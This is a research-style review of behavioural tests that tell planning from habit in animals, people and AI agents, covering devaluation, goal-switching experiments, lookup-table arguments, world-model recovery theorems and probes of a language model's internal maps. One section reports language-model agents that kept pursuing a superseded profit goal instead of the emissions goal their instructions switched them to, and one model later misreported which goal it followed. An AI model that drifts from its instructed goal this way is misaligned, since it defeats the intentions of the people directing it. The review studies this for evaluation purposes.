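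The first three steps follow the experiments on rats and people. The fourth is needed because the text a language model learned from may have described habits. If the untrained copy, which Schulz and Scheuber call a told copy, behaves like the trained one, a description of the training is enough to produce the result. If only the trained copy keeps responding for the worthless outcome, training must have added something that the description did not. This conclusion requires a separate check that the told copy can use such descriptions. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none used a told copy.

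In most reinforcement learning, a reward is only a number, so an experimenter running the silent version would have to make each response produce something recognizable, such as a named object, whose value could then change. The agent would also have to encounter the worthless object without making the response that used to earn it, because otherwise training would weaken the response directly. Announcing the change is simpler, but it puts the new information in the prompt, where the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained used information most flexibly. A model could therefore pass the announced version and fail the silent one.

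If an agent kept responding, the experimenter would still have to find out why. Schulz and Scheuber compare two explanations from research on compulsions:

| Explanation | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of which response earns what | Effect of silencing the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | little difference | poor | agent keeps responding |
| Excessively strong habit | agent keeps responding only after long training | good | agent stops responding |

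A model might be able to imitate the patterns in the first two columns from published text about habits. The pattern in the last column is harder to imitate because the experimenter changes the network but not its prompt. However, the test in the last column works only if the agent has separate parts for habits and goals, and an ordinary language model may not have them.

Engineers can build an agent with such parts. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, describe one that draws on a collection of 571 everyday habits. A language model predicts what each possible action would lead to and rates the result. The agent then takes the action with the highest total:

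total = goal weight × goal value + habit weight × habit strength

If the goal weight is 0.6 and the habit weight is 0.4, an action with a habit strength of 0.9 and a goal value of zero scores 0.36. A useful action with a goal value of 0.5 and no habit strength scores 0.30, so the agent follows the habit. An experimenter could easily turn off the habit component, but because the designers supplied the habits in advance, the agent couldn't show whether long training creates them.

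An agent that stops responding for an outcome that has become worthless is not necessarily planning, because a successor representation can also adjust to a changed reward, as *Predictive representations* (2024) notes.

### Agents that persist with an earlier goal

Experiments on goal switching come closer to devaluation than most tests of language-model agents. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The agents' main goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies they invested in, but they had instructions to pursue profit until the fund reached a target. They then had to switch to the main goal and sell the high-emission shares they had bought.

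Arike and colleagues compared each switching agent with one that had pursued the main goal from the start. They measured how much less of its budget the switching agent invested in low-emission companies, and how many more high-emission shares it still held at the end. If the comparison agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies and the switching agent put in 60%, the first score would be 0.2.

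The agents generally strayed further from the main goal when the profit phase had lasted longer, though models differed widely. GPT-4o mini strayed substantially after only 16 rounds of trading for profit. Across 240 runs with up to 64 rounds before the switch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested correctly afterward and only occasionally kept a few shares it should have sold. Agents were generally worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones.

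This looks like the effect of overtraining on devaluation, because agents with more practice are slower to abandon an action that no longer serves their goal. But the agents' weights never changed, and the earlier trades affected them only as text in the prompt. The switch gave them a different goal, whereas devaluation changes the value of an outcome. They also kept receiving market updates after the switch, unlike animals in an extinction test.

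Arike and colleagues changed the record of the profit phase to find the cause of the problem. Replacing it with filler of the same length mostly reduced the problem, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' past responses with meaningless sentences, the agents increasingly failed to act properly as these sentences accumulated. The agents may therefore have been continuing the pattern of their past responses, much as animals do in the account that attributes habit to repetition. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

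An agent can also fail to switch because the task is too hard for it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore recommends testing basic abilities first. The four models in the investment study date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues consider their test too easy to compare more capable models.

The agents' statements suggest another difference from habit. In runs where messages from staff and investors also pressed the agents to pursue profit, Arike and colleagues asked them at the end which goal they were following. GPT-4o mini named something close to the profit goal in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. A person with a strong habit may know that an action is pointless and do it anyway, whereas GPT-4o mini seems to have lost track of its goal. But it answered after reading the same record that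 had influenced its trades, so its answer is not independent evidence of what it was pursuing.

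## What behavior alone can and cannot establish

Different mechanisms can produce the same choices in tests on rats, people and artificial agents. The table below compares five mechanisms on the four main tests. In the first three tests, a subject passes if it makes the right first choice after a change. In the two-step task, it passes if its choices show the interaction between reward and transition.

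| Mechanism | Latent learning | Outcome devaluation | Transition change | Two-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | fails | fails | fails | fails, though some redesigned tasks make it seem to pass |
| Successor representation | passes if it has explored the maze | passes if it stores the outcome as a separate state | fails | passes if the transitions stay fixed |
| Cached values with replay | passes after enough replay | passes after enough replay | passes after enough replay | passes if it replays both first choices between trials |
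| Hidden-state inference with fixed rules | fails | fails unless it has practiced similar changes | fails unless it has practiced similar changes | passes after long practice with fixed transitions |
| Planning when choosing | passes | passes if it has registered the outcome's new value | passes if it has learned the new transition | passes if it understands the task |

Most of these entries follow from simulations by Russek et al. and Akam et al. The successor representation passes the two-step task because only the rewards change, so its stored predictions stay accurate and give the same values as planning. Hidden-state inference fails the latent learning test because it learns its rules from past reward, and Blodgett's unfed rats had never found food in the maze.

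A subject that uses replay can pass all four tests, so none of them identifies planning by itself. Combining them is more informative. If a subject adapts to a changed transition at once, with no pause for replay and no practice at similar changes, only the mechanism in the last row of the table explains the result, though the table includes only mechanisms that researchers have thought of.

### Choices from a lookup table

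In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. A simple machine searches the list for conversations that begin with what has been typed so far, picks one and types its next line. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

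A similar table could imitate a planner on the two-step task by listing the planner's choice after every possible history. Each trial has four possible results, because the subject reaches screen X or Y and either wins or doesn't. The table can leave out the subject's own choices because the earlier results determine them. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) makes the same point about conversation in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, where what the other side has typed determines the machine's replies.

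Twenty trials therefore have 4²⁰ possible histories, or about 1.1 trillion. The table needs about as many entries to cover both choices on every trial. At one bit each, they would take up 137 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. An animal could never learn such a table from experience, but a designer could fill it in by running a planner. The 201 trials of the original study have about 10¹²¹ possible histories, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

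These numbers are evidence against a lookup table but not against a compact rule. The strategy that uses the last reward as a cue has only four rules, such as choosing A after a reward at X, and it works for any number of trials. The numbers also apply only to a subject that could respond to every possible history. An experimenter sees one history per session, and a list of 40 choices would reproduce a 20-trial session exactly.

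Block considered the objection that his machine would be impossibly large, since an hour's test might require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He answered that he was arguing about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only had to be logically possible. He added that the laws of nature might allow it anyway, especially a smaller version that did only as well as most people. He also considered a reply from artificial intelligence research, that an intelligent system must avoid this kind of explosive growth, but he answered that this concedes his point by adding a condition on what happens inside the system. Similarly, an experimenter can reasonably rule out a huge table because a rat's brain could not hold it, but that conclusion depends on a fact about the brain as well as on the rat's choices.

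McDermott rejects Block's conclusion. He argues that a program could produce the table from a computational model of a mind. The table would then be an optimized version of that model, so he thinks anyone who credits the model with thought should credit the table too. Whether or not he is right about intelligence, a table made from a planner's choices reflects planning that finished before the first trial. A Dyna agent also plans before it chooses, on a smaller scale, when it updates its cached values between choices.

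### Recovering a transition model from choices

Choices reveal more when a subject can pursue many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, an observer can work out approximate transition probabilities from its choices alone.

Suppose an observer wants to know how often action A leads to screen X. She offers the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. If its first move is left, it must then try A ten times and reach X at most k times. If its first move is right, it must try A ten times and reach X more than k times. The agent can't control where A leads, so it should choose the more likely result. If A leads to X 70% of the time, the chances are:

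| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

The agent switches from right to left when k reaches 7, so the observer can infer that about seven attempts in ten succeed without ever seeing what A leads to.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can see which state it is in and doesn't choose at random. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in order. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability is then at most:

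√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the true transition probability P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 at a depth of 10, 0.07 at 100 and 0.02 at 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weak for short tasks. It can also be weak for rare transitions, because a small absolute error may be large compared with a probability close to zero.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the agents did not meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

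The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only one-step goals. A second theorem shows that even if such an agent always makes the best choice for reaching a desired state on its next move, its choices place no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. For example, an agent that chooses A to reach X and B to reach Y would be right whether each action works 51% or 100% of the time. The first choice in the two-step task is similar, since the subject only has to know which screen each symbol usually leads to.

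An agent that maximizes a single reward also reveals little. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* calculates that, for someone who starts out knowing nothing about the environment, learning the best policy for one reward gives:

information in bits = number of states × log₂(number of actions)

Specifying one of five actions for each of 20 states takes about 46 bits. A full transition model of the same environment has 1,900 independent probabilities. A rat working for one kind of food could therefore choose perfectly without showing most of what it would need to know to pursue other goals.

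### Extensions in 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. For these agents, the observer looks at which first move the agent makes more often. The agent must achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, because an agent that always flipped a coin would achieve at least half on either-or goals and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that, for agents that don't choose at random, simpler goals with only two alternative sequences of subgoals are enough.

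He also extended the theorem to agents that can't fully observe their state, and it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first move, such an agent can do as well as possible by acting at random, because it will eventually try A often enough. The only reasoning it needs is the arithmetic behind that first move. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly.

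The demand for competence at every goal is also hard to meet. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that for an imperfect agent that responds only to its current state and goal, no single limit on its failure rate can hold at every depth. They therefore test one transition at a time. A web-browsing agent, for example, may need to predict accurately what happens when it logs in, but not what happens on pages it never visits.

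For a transition that passes their test, the error is at most:

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P at 0.7, δ at 0.1 and a depth of 100, this gives a limit of 0.03, less than half the limit from the original theorem. However, the second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, so at a depth of 1,000 the original limit is slightly lower. The test also requires the true transition probability, so it can only check whether an agent's choices fit a probability the experimenter already knows.

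### A recoverable model need not be consulted

An observer can recover a transition probability from an agent that makes no predictions. In the example with ten attempts, k ranges from 0 to 10, so the agent could store its first moves in a list of 11 entries, with "right" for 0 to 6 and "left" for 7 to 10. The observer would still infer that A leads to X about 70% of the time, even though the list doesn't contain that probability and the agent only looks up a move. The agent could have learned the list by trial and error, with a cached value for each move under each goal.

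Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also write that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. This is true in the sense that a general agent must have acquired the information in a transition model, whatever its training or design. It doesn't follow that the agent is model-based in the sense of using that information to predict what each action would lead to, though the conference version's title, *General agents need world models*, could suggest that it is.

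The best argument that a general agent computes something from a model is the number of goals it can handle. The number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no agent could have practiced them all. But for a depth of n, the proof uses only n goals for each transition. With 20 states, five actions and a depth of 50, that is at most 100,000 goals, and a computer could easily store the right answers to all of them. A stored list becomes less plausible the more an agent succeeds at goals it has never practiced.

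The theorem also recovers the environment's actual transitions, not the agent's beliefs about them. A planner with a mistaken model may fail at too many goals for the theorem to apply, even though it consults its model before every choice. If an observer instead assumes that the agent acts competently according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, but she has then assumed part of what a behavioral test is meant to show.

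### Response times, planning depth and new combinations

Planning takes time, but response times alone can't establish that it occurred. McDermott points out that a table can imitate these too. A person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a convincing table would store a delay with every reply. Real animals presumably don't store such delays, but their response times are still ambiguous. People may choose slowly because two options are close in value, or quickly because an outdated plan makes the choice look easy.

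Experimenters can learn more by changing how much time subjects have before they act. Keramati and colleagues found that people in the three-stage task relied more on planning only one step ahead when under time pressure. Extra time helped Sokoban agents avoid mistakes. Results like these show that a subject does useful computation before it acts, but not that this computation involves predicting the outcomes of actions.

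Deeper tasks also provide weaker evidence of planning than they might seem to. In the three-stage task, a simple rule can produce the same choices after reward as planning two steps ahead. The rule is to remember which first choice most often leads to each of the four final states, and to repeat that choice when the state gives a reward. Like the four rules for the two-step task, this rule could develop through long practice.

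Depth is more informative when the starts and goals also vary. In a grid of 1,000 squares with four possible moves from each, a transition model needs 4,000 entries, while a table of the best move for every pair of start and goal needs almost a million. If an agent trains on a small share of these pairs and then finds good routes for the rest, it can't simply be repeating stored moves.

Another approach is to combine changes that the subject has met only separately. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-step task in which the transitions occasionally reverse, independently of the rewards, to stop animals from relying on fixed rules. The design also helps researchers distinguish brain activity that predicts the next state from activity that predicts reward. But the reversals only double the number of situations, so an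 animal that could tell which transitions currently applied might learn eight rules instead of four.

Learning a separate response for every situation becomes much harder when more parts of the environment can change independently. In a maze with six doors that can each be open or closed, and food in one of four rooms, there are 256 combinations. A planner that knows the layout can handle any of them once it learns which doors are open and where the food is. A learner with a separate response for each combination would fail on those it had not practiced. A neural network might still succeed on some new combinations because they resemble familiar ones, so the best tests use new combinations that require a different choice from the most similar familiar one.

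Success on such cases immediately after the change is about the strongest behavioral evidence of planning, because few other mechanisms that could produce it are both compact and learnable. Failure is ambiguous, because the subject may have planned with a wrong model.

### Combining behavior with internal activity

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows what researchers can gain by looking inside a model. It studies GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight language model. The researchers gave the model a text map of a grid, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and had it move to a goal one step at a time.

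The model did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected the grids, so it was not relying on particular arrangements. It could also fetch a key to open a door. But when there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. This behavior alone is consistent with a leftover association between keys and progress in games, or with a plan based on a mistaken belief that the key was needed.

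The researchers then trained small networks to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, and these networks identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly. They usually placed the model and its goal close to the right squares, but often missed walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Some of the model's mistakes may therefore have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate map, which an experimenter could not have known from the moves alone.

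This evidence is limited because some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. Also, the model's moves overall fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, at 87% compared with 83%. If the model were simply planning on the reconstructed map, its moves should fit that map better. The researchers suggest that the reconstruction lost information because it reduced less definite activity to a single square for the model and one for its goal.

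They also tried to read the model's future moves. They could predict its next move 42% of the time before it wrote out its reasoning and 66% of the time afterward. Before the reasoning, they correctly predicted the next five moves in 7% of cases, while random guessing would succeed in about 0.1%. Random guessing is a low standard, however, because a route through a grid often repeats the same direction.

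Information that researchers can read from a network may not affect what the network does. To test whether the maps affected the model's choices, the researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid where the model or its goal was in a different place. The choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing activity in a single layer at the positions where they had read the maps had no effect. The study therefore provides good evidence that the model represents its surroundings, but weaker evidence that it uses these maps to choose. The evidence that Sokoban agents use their stored plans is stronger, because changing those plans changed their moves.

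### Two definitions of a planner

Whether a system counts as a planner depends partly on what "planner" means. On one view, argued by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as a rational agent with them reliably predicts its behavior. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) built on Dennett's work and proposed measuring a system's goal-directedness by how well an assumed set of preferences predicts its choices. By this standard, a system is a planner if people can reliably predict its choices, including when circumstances change, by assuming that it consults a model.

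On the other view, whether a system plans depends on what it computes. Block gives the example of a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly without planning any of the moves. This view doesn't require every planner to work as people do. Block accepts that Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent, and rules out only certain ways of producing the behavior, such as looking up a stored reply. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against him that the linguistic behavior of a machine that looks up its replies, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

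Classifying an agent by what it computes and classifying it by how it behaves can give different answers. PlaNet plans, but it did not adapt to a changed reward as planners usually do. A Dyna agent that has had enough time for replay may behave exactly like a planner, even though it only looks up cached values when it acts.

Dennett's standard is often enough to predict what a system will do in familiar conditions. The mechanism matters more when conditions differ from those of the test. For example, a Dyna agent that passes a test after a pause may fail when it has to act immediately.

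The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes agentic planning as making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Read literally, this description requires the second view, because "on the basis of" refers to what produces the system's actions. A table of moves would not qualify, even if an observer could recover a transition model from it.

However, Carlsmith's definition does not clearly require planning at the moment of choice. A Dyna agent uses its model to revise its values in advance, and whether those values count as a plan is open to interpretation. Behavioral tests can provide evidence that a system meets the definition, especially if the system succeeds on many new combinations of goals and changes. Confirming that it meets the definition requires evidence that the system contains a model and that altering the model changes its behavior.
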